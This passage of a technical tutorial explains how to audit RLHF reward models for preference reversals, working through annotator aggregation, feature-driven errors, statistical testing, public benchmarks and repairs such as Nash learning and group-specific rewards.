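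They also fitted a linear reward to the same features using a method that penalizes these contradictions directly. This reward contradicted only 0.44% of unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the other majority preferences. As in the two-feature example, the features could represent most of the preferences that the Bradley-Terry fit got wrong.

The researchers appear to have counted errors on the same rankings that they used to fit the rewards. This favors the method that penalizes contradictions, and error rates on new statements could be higher for both methods. They also used frozen features from a much smaller network than a modern reward model uses. The 2.24% figure shows that the problem occurs with real preferences, but it isn't an estimate for a fine-tuned reward model.

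#### Finding the feature responsible

If shared features cause the errors, the errors should follow a pattern. In the two-feature example, the model gets only one pair wrong, and in that pair the better response has less of the first feature, which has the larger weight. The tester can look for a similar pattern with length, bulleted lists, a confident tone, or any other feature that is easy to measure.

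For length, the tester divides the unanimous pairs into those where the preferred response is longer and those where it is shorter. Suppose the results are:

| Preferred response | Pairs | Contradicted by the model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Shorter | 400 | 32 | 8% |

The difference is 7 points, about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model probably gives too much weight to length or to something correlated with it, such as detail. If the error rates were similar in both rows, length would be a poor explanation and the tester could test another feature.

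A tester who tries many features will find some patterns by chance, so any pattern should be confirmed on new pairs. The tester can also separate length from detail by padding the shorter response with repetition, checking that a panel still unanimously prefers it to the other response, and scoring it again. If padding alone corrects the model's order in most of the contradicted pairs, the model is rewarding length itself.

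## Testing a trained reward model step by step

Each of the previous sections gave a check for one cause of reversals. A tester with a newly trained reward model doesn't yet know which cause to look for, or whether any pair is reversed, so the procedure below starts with a broad comparison on a small set of prompts. The tester then runs the specific checks on the pairs that look wrong and estimates how often reversals happen in use.

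### Fix the reference order in advance

Before looking at any scores, the tester writes down the reference order, whose preferences count, and how a reversal is defined. In the painkiller example, the same scores contained zero, one or two reversals depending on the reference. A tester who chose the reference after seeing the scores could pick whichever one gave the best-looking number.

The plan should also exclude from the reversal rate any pairs that the reference doesn't settle, such as those in cycles or with tied votes. Counting them as correct would make a reward model look better when people disagreed more.

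### Build the audit panel

A workable panel has 50 prompts with four responses each. Four responses make six pairs, so 30 labels per pair come to 50 × 6 × 30 = 9,000 labels. At two minutes a label, that is 300 hours of work. If 30 people label all six pairs for each prompt and each person judges 10 prompts, the tester needs 150 people.

The number of labels needed rises quickly with the number of responses. Ten responses per prompt would make 45 pairs and require 67,500 labels. Two responses would require only 1,500 labels, but there would be no third response to cause a reversal. If the reference is average utility, the same people also have to rate each response, which adds 6,000 ratings.

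The tester should draw the prompts from real use, but four ordinary samples from one model may be too similar to show any disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested 21 language models on 60 everyday prompts and found that only 15% of four-response sets included an answer reflecting traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized economic and physical security. Asking a single model to write four responses representing diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

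A tester could therefore take two responses from the deployed model and ask for two more that differ in values or style. This makes reversals more common in the panel than in deployment, so the tester also needs to record how often the deployed model gives each kind of response.

### Compare three orders

For each prompt, the tester works out the reference order, the order from a free-score fit to the panel's votes, and the reward model's order. Suppose the 300 pairs come out like this:

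| Free-score fit | Reward model | Pairs | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches reference | Matches reference | 240 | No reversal |
| Reversed | Reversed | 24 | Aggregation |
| Matches reference | Reversed | 30 | The model |
| Reversed | Matches reference | 6 | Two errors that cancel out |

The reward model puts 54 pairs, or 18%, in the wrong order. The free-score fit, which uses no neural network, also gets 24 of them wrong, so a better network would probably not help on those. The three-response example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90% belongs in this group. On the other 30, the votes give the right order but the model doesn't, as in the two-feature example where everyone preferred y to z.

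The disagreement on those 30 pairs may come from the training data rather than the network, because the reward model learned from different people, who compared different responses in different proportions. To check, the tester can add the panel's labels for half of the prompts to the training data, retrain, and see whether the order improves on the other half. If it does, that suggests the original labels were the problem. If the errors remain even on the prompts whose labels the tester added, shared features are the more likely cause.

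### Why held-out accuracy can miss a reversal

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out labels, which is how often it gives the chosen response the higher score. This is a weak test for reversals. In the three-response example, the reversed order b, a, c agrees with 40% of the labels on a and b, 60% of those on a and c, and 90% of those on b and c. Its average agreement is 63.3%, compared with 70% for the best possible order, a, b, c.

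A tester wouldn't normally know that 70% was the ceiling. Annotators in an early RLHF project agreed with each other only 72% of the time, so a tester could easily attribute an accuracy of 63.3% to ordinary noise.

The effect is smaller still when the model reverses only some pairs. Reversing a pair with a 60–40 vote lowers accuracy on that pair's labels by 20 points. If the model reverses 5% of the pairs in a test set this way, overall accuracy falls by one point, about the standard error for a test with 2,000 labels.

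Sometimes reversing two responses doesn't change accuracy at all. If annotators compare a and b only with a fixed baseline c, the orders a, b, c and b, a, c both agree with 75% of the labels. When the correct order is defined by average utility, the reversed order can even have higher accuracy. In the example where 60% of people weakly prefer z and 40% strongly prefer y, scoring z higher agrees with 60% of the labels, while correctly scoring y higher agrees with 40%.

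Checking the model against the majority vote on each pair makes errors easier to see. In the three-response example, the reversed order then gets two out of three pairs right instead of all three. But this check requires several labels per pair, and it doesn't help with average utility.

### How many labels the tests need

In the three-response example, a chi-square test at the 5% significance level needs about 29 labels per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fit. This assumes that different people judge each pair. Showing that most people prefer a to b takes about 194 labels on that pair, at the same power and significance level.

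The misfit is easier to detect because all three pairs contribute to it. Each observed win rate is 13.6 points from the fitted one, while the vote between a and b is only 10 points from a tie.

Establishing a small majority takes many more labels than establishing a large one. The last column below applies when the tester corrects for testing all 300 pairs, as explained in the next subsection.

| Share preferring a | Labels for one pair | Labels per pair when testing 300 |
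|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 2,119 |
| 60% | 194 | 527 |
| 65% | 85 | 232 |
| 70% | 47 | 129 |
| 80% | 20 | 55 |

For a 55% majority, the table lists more labels than the 270 or so given earlier, because the vote now has to rule out a tie as well as favor the right response.

With 30 labels per pair, the panel can detect large misfits but can't reliably identify the majority preference when the vote is close. A 60–40 majority would be statistically significant only about 18% of the time. The misfit test also loses some power with four responses because it has three degrees of freedom instead of one, so detecting the same total misfit would take about 40 labels per pair.

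### Avoid false alarms across 300 pairs

Even a perfect reward model would appear to reverse some pairs. If 60% of people prefer the higher-scoring response in every pair, most people in a random sample of 30 will prefer the other response about 10% of the time. Among 300 pairs, the tester would count about 29 reversals even though the model had reversed none.

Significance tests reduce this number but still produce some false alarms when the tester checks many pairs, as with average ratings. The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, but detecting a 60–40 majority requires 527 labels per pair, or about 158,000 for the whole panel.

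Testing in two stages requires far fewer labels. In the example above, the tester would collect new labels only for the 54 apparent reversals. Correcting for 54 tests requires about 430 labels per pair, or about 23,000 in total. The labels must be new because the tester selected pairs whose original votes went against the model, so those votes exaggerate the problem.

A tester who can accept a few false alarms can use the Benjamini-Hochberg method instead. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the pair is really tied. The tester sorts the 54 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than its rank times 0.05/54. That pair and all those before it count as reversals. For the tenth pair, the limit is 0.0093, ten times the Bonferroni limit. If the tests are independent, false alarms will make up at most 5% of the reported reversals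 on average.

The second stage should also include a random sample of pairs that looked correct. When the reward model reverses a 60–40 majority, the 30-person vote contradicts it only about 82% of the time. In the remaining cases, the vote is tied or wrongly agrees with the model.

#### Resample people, not labels

Each label on a single pair comes from a different person, so calculations for single pairs can treat labels as independent. Calculations that combine many pairs can't, because if someone likes long answers, that taste will affect all 60 of their labels.

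Suppose the tester wants to know how often people prefer the longer response. If any two labels from the same person have a correlation of even 0.05, the 9,000 labels contain only as much information as about 2,300 independent ones.

The tester can account for this by resampling people. In each round, the tester draws 150 people at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, keeps all the labels each person gave, and recalculates the votes, the free-score fits and the reversal rate. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. To generalize beyond the 50 prompts, the tester should resample the prompts as well.

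#### Check whether a few labels decide the order

Resampling shows how much the results vary by chance, but an order may also depend on a few unusual labels. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a quick way to find them. The method estimates how much each label affects the score gap between two models, deletes the labels that do most to keep the leader ahead, and refits the scores. If the order changes, it depended on those labels. The method can miss some cases, but the refit confirms every change it reports.

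Deleting 2 of 57,477 human votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. In those two votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, was much more stable. Changing its top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

Unexpected losses have a large effect because the Bradley-Terry fit matches each model's predicted wins to its observed wins. Deleting a loss leaves the observed wins unchanged but lowers the predicted wins by the model's fitted probability of winning that match. Deleting a loss that had a fitted probability of 5% therefore lowers the predicted wins by 0.95, almost twice the 0.5 for a loss in an even match.

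The Arena result mostly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were easier to change when the scores were closer. They also found that some rankings that looked settled based on resampled confidence intervals changed after a few deletions.

Audit panels are much smaller than Chatbot Arena, so this matters more for them. In the three-response example with 30 labels per pair, b has 39 wins and a has 36, so deleting four of b's wins over a would put a first. For each confirmed reversal, the tester should report how many deletions would undo it and read the labels involved. The tester shouldn't delete labels just because they are unusual, since they may come from a minority with a lot at stake.

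### Run the specific checks on flagged pairs

The tester can save money by starting with checks that use existing data, such as removing or copying responses, comparing fitted with observed win rates, and fitting each group of annotators separately. Checks that need new labels, such as collecting ratings or assigning annotators at random, come next. Retraining the reward model comes last because it is usually the most expensive.

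The tester can also reword the prompt without changing its meaning and score the same responses again, which requires no new labels. If their order changes, the model's scores are unstable, and disagreement among annotators is unlikely to explain the error.

A reversed pair may have several causes. For example, a third response may reverse the pair in the free-score fit while the network also gives too much weight to length. Fixing only one problem would leave the pair reversed, so the tester should run all the quick checks even after finding a likely cause.

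### Report the reversal rate

A simple reversal rate counts every pair equally, but some reversals matter more than others. The two responses may rarely occur in use, or their scores may be so close that later training hardly distinguishes them. Here is a small example with four pairs:

| Pair | Reward model's order | Score gap | Share of pairs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversed | 0.1 | 5% |
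| 2 | Reversed | 2.0 | 20% |
| 3 | Correct | 1.0 | 45% |
| 4 | Correct | 0.5 | 30% |

The reward model reverses two of the four pairs, or 50%. Weighted by how often they occur in use, the rate falls to 25%. To include the score gaps as well, the tester multiplies each pair's gap by its share and divides the total for reversed pairs by the total for all pairs:

(0.05 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 2.0) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 2.0 + 0.45 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 40%

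The rate rises because pair 2 has by far the largest gap. The calculation divides one total gap by another, so multiplying all of the model's scores by a constant wouldn't change the result. The tester should report all three rates with confidence intervals, along with the number of undecided pairs.

A reward model can give two responses very different scores even when people don't strongly prefer either one. Zhang and colleagues tested a large public reward model on MultiPref pairs. When annotators agreed on a winner, the model's scores implied an average win rate of 84% for the response it scored higher. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the average was still 76%. The score gap is therefore useful for estimating how strongly the reward model will influence training, but not for measuring the harm to users.

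### Plant reversals to test the procedure

In a planted test, simulated annotators with known values supply the labels. The tester therefore knows the correct order, which is never certain with real annotators, and can count how many pairs the reward model gets right. Aiyer and Shao used this approach to test ranking methods, and a tester can also apply it to the whole training process.

The tester keeps the real prompts, responses and choice of pairs, but replaces the labels with ones from simulated annotators. A language model might sort the responses into three styles, which the simulated annotators value according to the table in the three-response example. These values have to depend on something the reward model can detect in the text, or the model can't learn them.

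At least two versions are necessary. In one, all annotators share the same values and make random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In the other, annotators belong to groups with different values. Suppose the tester trains the same reward model on each version and checks 500 pairs of responses in styles a and b:

| Simulated annotators | Reversed by unlimited-data free-score fit | Reversed by reward model |
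|---|---|---|
| Shared values | 0 | 15 |
| Groups of 60%, 30% and 10% | 500 | 430 |

The 15 reversals in the first row come from limited data or the network itself, because aggregation causes none in that version. In the second row, the model reproduces most of the reversals the theory predicts. If it had reversed only 20 pairs, the tester would conclude that the network wasn't combining comparisons across prompts the way the theory assumes.

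The tester should then run the audit on these models to see how well the audit works. In the three-response example, there is only about a 45% chance that a random panel of 30 people votes for response a and the free-score fit puts response b first. If all 50 prompts had this problem, the audit would show the pattern on about 22 of them. If only five did, the audit would have a 5% chance of missing the problem completely.

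A planted test shows how training handles a particular kind of disagreement, but not how common that disagreement is. Basing the simulated values on real ratings can make the test more realistic, but the tester still needs the panel to find out whether real people disagree in that way.

### What public benchmarks can show

Public benchmarks are much cheaper than a new panel, but they mostly test whether a reward model recognizes good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones. The best model in the paper's main results averaged 84.1%.

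Malik and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers because preferences are subjective. People have little reason to disagree about these answers, so an error usually comes from the reward model itself. The benchmark can't detect aggregation problems because it has no individual preferences to combine.

One part of the benchmark is more relevant to reversals. It contains 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. A poor result suggests that the model scores some answers much higher than others for no good reason, which could also affect pairs where people do have a preference.

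Scores on *RewardBench 2* predict performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, they correlated at 0.87 with results from picking the best of 16 responses. The correlation was much weaker for reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar language models, while some higher-scoring reward models did worse because they started from a different base model or used different training prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

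#### Benchmarks with different preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adjust to different users. Each of the 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each written to suit one of those responses. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual explanation suits a workshop for teenagers.

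The best of 24 reward models chose the more suitable response in 70.0% of pairs. The highest accuracy for picking the most suitable of four responses was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the prompt states the preference, these errors come from the model and not from aggregation. They suggest that stating hidden context in the prompt may not be enough for a reward model to use it correctly.

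Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice. The model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions of a prompt only 58% of the time. The test is strict, since swapping even the bottom two responses counts as a failure, but the result shows why a tester should try rewording prompts before blaming the annotators. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so results with real users could differ.

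*RMGAP* tests whether the final scores are right, but not what the reward model has learned about a response. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied this by freezing reward models and training a simple classifier on their final internal states to predict qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness. UltraRM-13B's average of 74.4% across six qualities hid a weakness on harmlessness, where it scored only 54.5% even though there were just two possible answers.

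A classifier trained on the reward model's features can help explain a reversal in the model's scores. If the classifier can't tell two responses apart by their safety, the model may lack the necessary features. If it can but the unsafe response still scores higher, the problem probably lies in how the model combines its features or in the labels it learned from. A successful classifier doesn't show that the reward model orders the responses correctly, because the classifier has its own weights and can use information that the reward model's score ignores.

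### What public datasets can show

Datasets with identified annotators come closer to an audit panel, but each lacks something:

| Dataset | Responses per prompt | People judging the same responses | Main limitation for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 | No third response |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 3 to 5 | No third response |
| PRISM | Up to 4 at first | 1 | No vote on a shared set |
| Community Alignment | 4 | At least 10 for 2,582 sets | Too few people to settle close votes |

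MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000. Both are large enough to test a reward model on pairs where all annotators agreed, and HelpSteer2's ratings also allow a rough comparison with average utility. Neither can show a reversal caused by a third response to the same prompt.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has more detailed information about each person, covering 1,500 people and linking every rating to an anonymous profile. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants wrote their own opening prompts and rated up to four responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to hidden scores from 1 to 100. These ratings show strength of preference, but because everyone wrote their own prompts, a tester can't take a vote on any one set of responses. The tester would have to group similar prompts, and the people in each group would still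 have asked different questions.

Community Alignment is the closest match to an audit panel. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of four responses, which gives up to 15,492 pairs. But if 60% of people prefer one response, a vote of ten people favors it only 63% of the time and ties 20% of the time. A tester can still estimate average rates across many prompts, but needs new labels to confirm a particular reversal. *PLURAL* (2026) is a newer dataset covering several countries, with about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Before using it as a panel, a tester would need to check how many people judged the same responses.

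The result also depends on whether a dataset records full rankings or only each person's favorite. If people in the three-response example pick only a favorite, a gets 60%, b gets 30% and c gets 10%. Counting each choice as a win over the other two responses gives a 67% of the labels against b and 86% against c, while b gets 75% against c. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these numbers perfectly and puts a first. The reversal disappears because the data no longer includes the preference for b over c among people who like a best. Data built this way always fits the formula if everyone sees the same responses, so the misfit test can't detect a problem.

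### From symptom to cause

The table below lists the patterns that a tester is most likely to see and how to confirm the cause of each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check |
|---|---|---|
| The free-score fit contradicts a clear majority | Comparisons with a third response | Remove each of the other responses in turn and refit |
| The order changes when the tester copies or reweights responses | The mix of responses compared | Refit using the deployed model's mix of answers |
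| The votes favor one response but the average rating favors the other | A minority with strong preferences | Collect ratings from a larger panel and repeat some comparisons |
| Every group's own fit gives the right order but the pooled fit doesn't | Different people or goals behind different pairs | Assign annotators at random and collect new labels |
| The free-score fit is right, but the model's errors follow length or format | Features shared between responses | Change only that feature and score the response again |
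| The free-score fit is right, and the model's errors follow no clear pattern | Training data that differ from the panel | Add some of the panel's labels to the training data and test on other prompts |
| The model's order changes when the tester rewords the prompt | Unstable scores | Score several more versions of the prompt |
| The order changes after a few deletions or between resamples | A near-tie or too few labels | Collect new labels on that pair |
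| The majority votes form a cycle | No majority order exists | Resample the annotators and report the pairs as undecided if the cycle remains |

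## What a reversal does to the trained model, and how to remove it

The harm from a reversal depends on how hard the developer trains the language model to raise the scores. With enough of this training, a small error in the scores can determine almost every answer the model gives.

### How training magnifies a small gap

In the usual set-up, the developer trains the language model to maximize

average score − (1/τ) × drift

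Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model's response probabilities and those of the starting model. The tilt τ sets how weak the penalty is, so a high tilt lets training move further. If training reaches the best possible result, every response to a prompt ends up with

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(τ × score)

after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of b over a by e^(τ × gap), where the gap is b's score minus a's. In the three-response example the gap is about 0.146. At τ = 1, that multiplies the odds by 1.16, which few people would notice. At τ = 20, it multiplies them by about 18.

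If the starting model gives a, b and c equally often, the results are:

| Tilt τ | a | b | c | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 40% | 46% | 14% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 41% | 54% | 5% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 32% | 67% | 0.2% | 3.8 |
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 3.0 |

Light training helps because it mostly makes c less likely, and the scores correctly rank c last. Once c is nearly gone, further training only moves probability from a to b. Above a tilt of about 7.5, the trained model is worse on average than the model the developer started with. Lowering the tilt is the easiest way to limit the damage, but the model then also learns less from the pairs that the scores order correctly.

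A tilt τ that is safe for one reward model may be too high for another, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling τ. The starting probabilities matter too. If the starting model produced response *a* 18 times as often as response *b*, the two would be about equally common after training at τ = 20.

Picking the best of n samples works differently, because only the order of the scores matters. With equal starting probabilities, b wins whenever it is sampled at least once, which happens with probability 1 − (2/3)^n. With four samples that is 80%, and it would still be 80% if the gap between b and a were only 0.001. Average utility is 3.8 with two samples, falls back to 3.6 with three, and drops to 3.4 with four, which is already worse than showing a random sample.

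### How much utility a method can lose

In the three-response example, a model that always answers b gets an average utility of 2.8. The best achievable average is 6, which is 2.1 times as high. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 1 would never lose any utility.

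Their model covers one prompt. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, people choose between two responses by the logistic rule with the same sharpness β, and the developer has unlimited labels and no neural network to worry about. Most of the results come down to one quantity:

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many responses. Nash learning from human feedback, which the next subsection explains, achieves D exactly. Reward-based training without a drift penalty has a distortion above D, but never above D². For very sharp annotators, its distortion is at least about β, which is roughly twice D. These results also apply to DPO.

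| Sharpness β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

D measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. It is the curve's slope at 0 divided by its average slope between 0 and β, so it is the largest factor by which votes can undercount a strong preference relative to weak ones.

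The populations that force a distortion of D are simple. Suppose β = 4.6 and 2.3% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every vote splits 50–50, so the labels don't show which response is different. But its average utility is 0.023, while each of the others averages 0.0098. When there are many responses, a guess will nearly always miss the best one.

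#### The drift penalty and the choice of pairs

Reward-based training can do much worse when it has to stay close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Here is an example built on the same pattern as their proof, with β = 10:

| Share of people | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

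Suppose c makes up 99.9% of the responses that annotators compare. Response b beats c 0.105% of the time and a beats it only 0.062% of the time, so b gets a higher score than a, even though 73% of people would choose a over b. Without a drift penalty, this does no harm because training leads the model to c, the best response. But if the starting model almost never produces c, the penalty can keep c rare. Training then favors b, whose average utility is about a hundredth of a's.

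The guarantee for Nash learning stays at D under any limit on drift, provided the trained model is compared with the best model within that limit. It also holds however the developer chooses pairs, as long as every pair gets some labels. By contrast, the distortion of reward-based training can be arbitrarily large at any β when some pairs get more labels than independent draws would give them. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, for example, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

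These are worst cases, with populations chosen to be as bad as possible. In the drift example, annotators mostly compared a response that the starting model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-based training can be when the compared responses come from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues, subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

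The ratio also depends on where zero is on the scale of values. If everyone in the three-response example valued every response 10 points more, the ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.25, though their preferences would be the same. D grows without limit as annotators make fewer errors, so the theory gives no guarantee for annotators who never make errors, like those in the example.

### Learning from win rates without scores

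Developers can repair a reversal by changing the data, for example by down-weighting near-duplicates or collecting strengths of preference. They can also change what they train the model to do, for example by dropping the scores and using the win rates directly.

The target is then a maximal lottery, the mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. In the three-response example, a beats both b and c by 60 to 40, a margin of 20 points. If a mixture gives b and c a combined share of q, always giving response a beats that mixture by 20q points. In a maximal lottery, q must therefore be 0, so all the weight goes to a. The 80-point margin of b over c doesn't affect this result, although it put b first in the Bradley-Terry fit.

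Nash learning trains a language model towards such a mixture. A network predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and the developer uses these predictions to train the language model against responses from versions of itself. This takes more computation than ordinary training, in which a reward model scores each response once, because the developer has to generate the competing responses and judge pairs.

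The drift penalty can bring the reversal back. In the penalized game that Halpern and colleagues describe, the solution has the same form as before, except that a win rate replaces the score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(τ × win rate against the trained model's own responses)

This win rate is a Borda score, with the trained model's answers as the comparison distribution. As an earlier section showed, a has a higher Borda score than b only when c makes up less than a quarter of the responses. Starting from equal probabilities, that takes a tilt of about 1.6. Below it, Nash learning still raises b more than a. At τ = 20, it gives a 82% of the time, b 15% and c 3%. (These tilts multiply win rates, so they aren't comparable with the ones in the first table.)

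When majorities form a cycle, a maximal lottery mixes the responses in it, and a few changed votes can shift the weights abruptly. Suppose a beats b with 60% of the vote, b beats c with 80%, and a beats c with 51%. The lottery then puts all its weight on a. If two people in a hundred change their minds, so that c beats a with 51%, the weights become 73% for a, 2% for b and 24% for c. A drift penalty smooths this jump, but a tester should still expect unstable results near ties.

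#### Majorities are still majorities

Nash learning doesn't recover average utility. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

With β = 1, medium summaries beat both of the others with 50.3% of the vote. They have the highest Borda score, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them first. A maximal lottery also puts all its weight on them, so switching to one does not remove the reversal.

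The effects of pooling annotators can also remain after switching to Nash learning. When medical experts write most of the specialized questions, the win rate on those questions reflects the experts' tastes, and Nash learning uses that win rate without correcting it. Like a reward model, the preference network can also make errors from shared features.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

In the three-response example, a model that always answers with response a gives 40% of people a response they find worthless. If the developer knows who belongs to which group, it can fit a separate reward model to each group's labels and give each group the response that its model scores highest. Everyone within a group agrees, so no group's scores contain a reversal. Average utility becomes 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.1, which is more than any single response would give.

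Developers usually form the groups from demographics or by clustering people whose labels look alike, according to Halpern and colleagues. If the groups don't match how preferences divide, people within each group still disagree, and their combined preferences can still produce reversals. When the hidden context is the goal people judge by rather than who they are, the developer can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide openly how to combine them.

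When one model has to serve everyone, the developer can average the groups' scores, weighted by group size. Comparisons determine each group's scores only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves the order of the averages the same, but it can change which group looks worst off. The developer therefore can't rely on these scores to maximize the worst-off group's score, though doing so may seem fairer. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of this kind gives the same order for every set of scores that fits the data.

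Averaging the groups' fitted gaps can even favor the response that a minority strongly prefers. In the population where 60% weakly prefer z and 40% strongly prefer y, if both groups have the same sharpness, the fitted gaps are β in favor of z and 3β in favor of y. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.6β in favor of y. This fails if the minority's gap is larger only because its members were more careful, or if nobody makes errors, because the fitted gaps then have no finite size.

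Training the language model directly, without reward models, doesn't work well here. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that does this and converges on the right answer when every group labels every pair. But it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree, and they prove that no such loss can use the rest. Separate reward models can use the remaining pairs, but they require considerably more training and storage.

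#### Overlapping groups

People belong to several groups at once. With 10 overlapping groups there are up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, and few would have enough labels to train a separate reward model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that keeps one mixture of responses per group. Someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of those groups' mixtures, and each comparison that person makes updates all of those mixtures.

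With enough comparisons, the method achieves the distortion bound D in every group at once. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it roughly doubles if the smallest group is half the size. The guarantee improves towards 1 for groups whose members share a favorite response. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can guarantee better than D.

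Brodkey and colleagues tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training and used other people's ratings to measure utility. For each method, they divided the best fixed mixture's utility by the method's utility in each group, took the ratio for the worst group, and averaged it over many runs. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of 16 personas.

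| Method | Coffee, worst group | Sky answers, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, everyone pooled | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, everyone pooled | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each response | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, both pooled methods raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several subgroups. The worst-off group under each method would have done better with a random coffee. Random choice did badly on the sky question because two of the six answers were wrong.

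The method clearly outperforms the pooled methods, but the tests used fixed responses and didn't train a language model. The researchers also chose the coffee groups partly by judgment, after looking at a reserved sample and with some earlier exposure to the data. The method needs each person's groups as input when it answers, not only during training, which may be acceptable for groups based on coffee but not for those based on religion or income. Halpern and colleagues add that close personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

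### Optimizing a low quantile

Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues used that range to build a cautious reward, scoring each response by its 0.01-quantile, the value that its utility falls below only 1% of the time. A very helpful but harmful response has a wide range, so it gets a low score.

They tested this on the 187 jailbreak pairs from the experiment with mixed goals:

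| Reward model trained on both goals | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten fixed values, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten fixed values, 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version of the cautious reward cut the errors from 47 pairs to 25 and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The model trained only on harmlessness made just 7 errors, so knowing the goal behind each label reduced errors far more than caution did. The earlier caveats about this 2023 experiment still apply, and it did not include training a language model on the cautious reward.

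The low quantile suits a developer whose reference order ranks responses mainly by how well they avoid the worst outcome. If the reference order is based on average utility or majority preference, using the low quantile can create new reversals. In the three-response example, the 0.01-quantiles of a, b and c are 0, 1 and 2, so ranking by that quantile gives c, b, a, the opposite of the reference order.

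Ranking responses cautiously, by a low quantile, can also penalize a response for how the developer collected its labels. In the example with careless and careful annotators, the 0.01-quantile of the fitted range is about −27 for response a and 0.03 for response b, so response a drops to last place even though everyone agreed that it was best.

### The same repairs on two examples

No repair is best in every case. The table below applies each one to the three-response example and to the painkiller example, where x wins the direct votes but z has the highest average utility. The results assume that the tilt is very high, the win rates are accurate, and the quantiles are computed from true utilities.

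| Method | Three responses: answer and average utility | Painkiller: answer and average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | b, 2.8 | y, 2.1 |
| Maximal lottery | a, 6 | x, 2.0 |
| Separate rewards, groups known | each group's favorite, 7.1 | each group's favorite, 4.0 |
| 0.01-quantile | c, 2 | y and z tie, 2.1 or 2.6 |
| Best single response | a, 6 | z, 2.6 |

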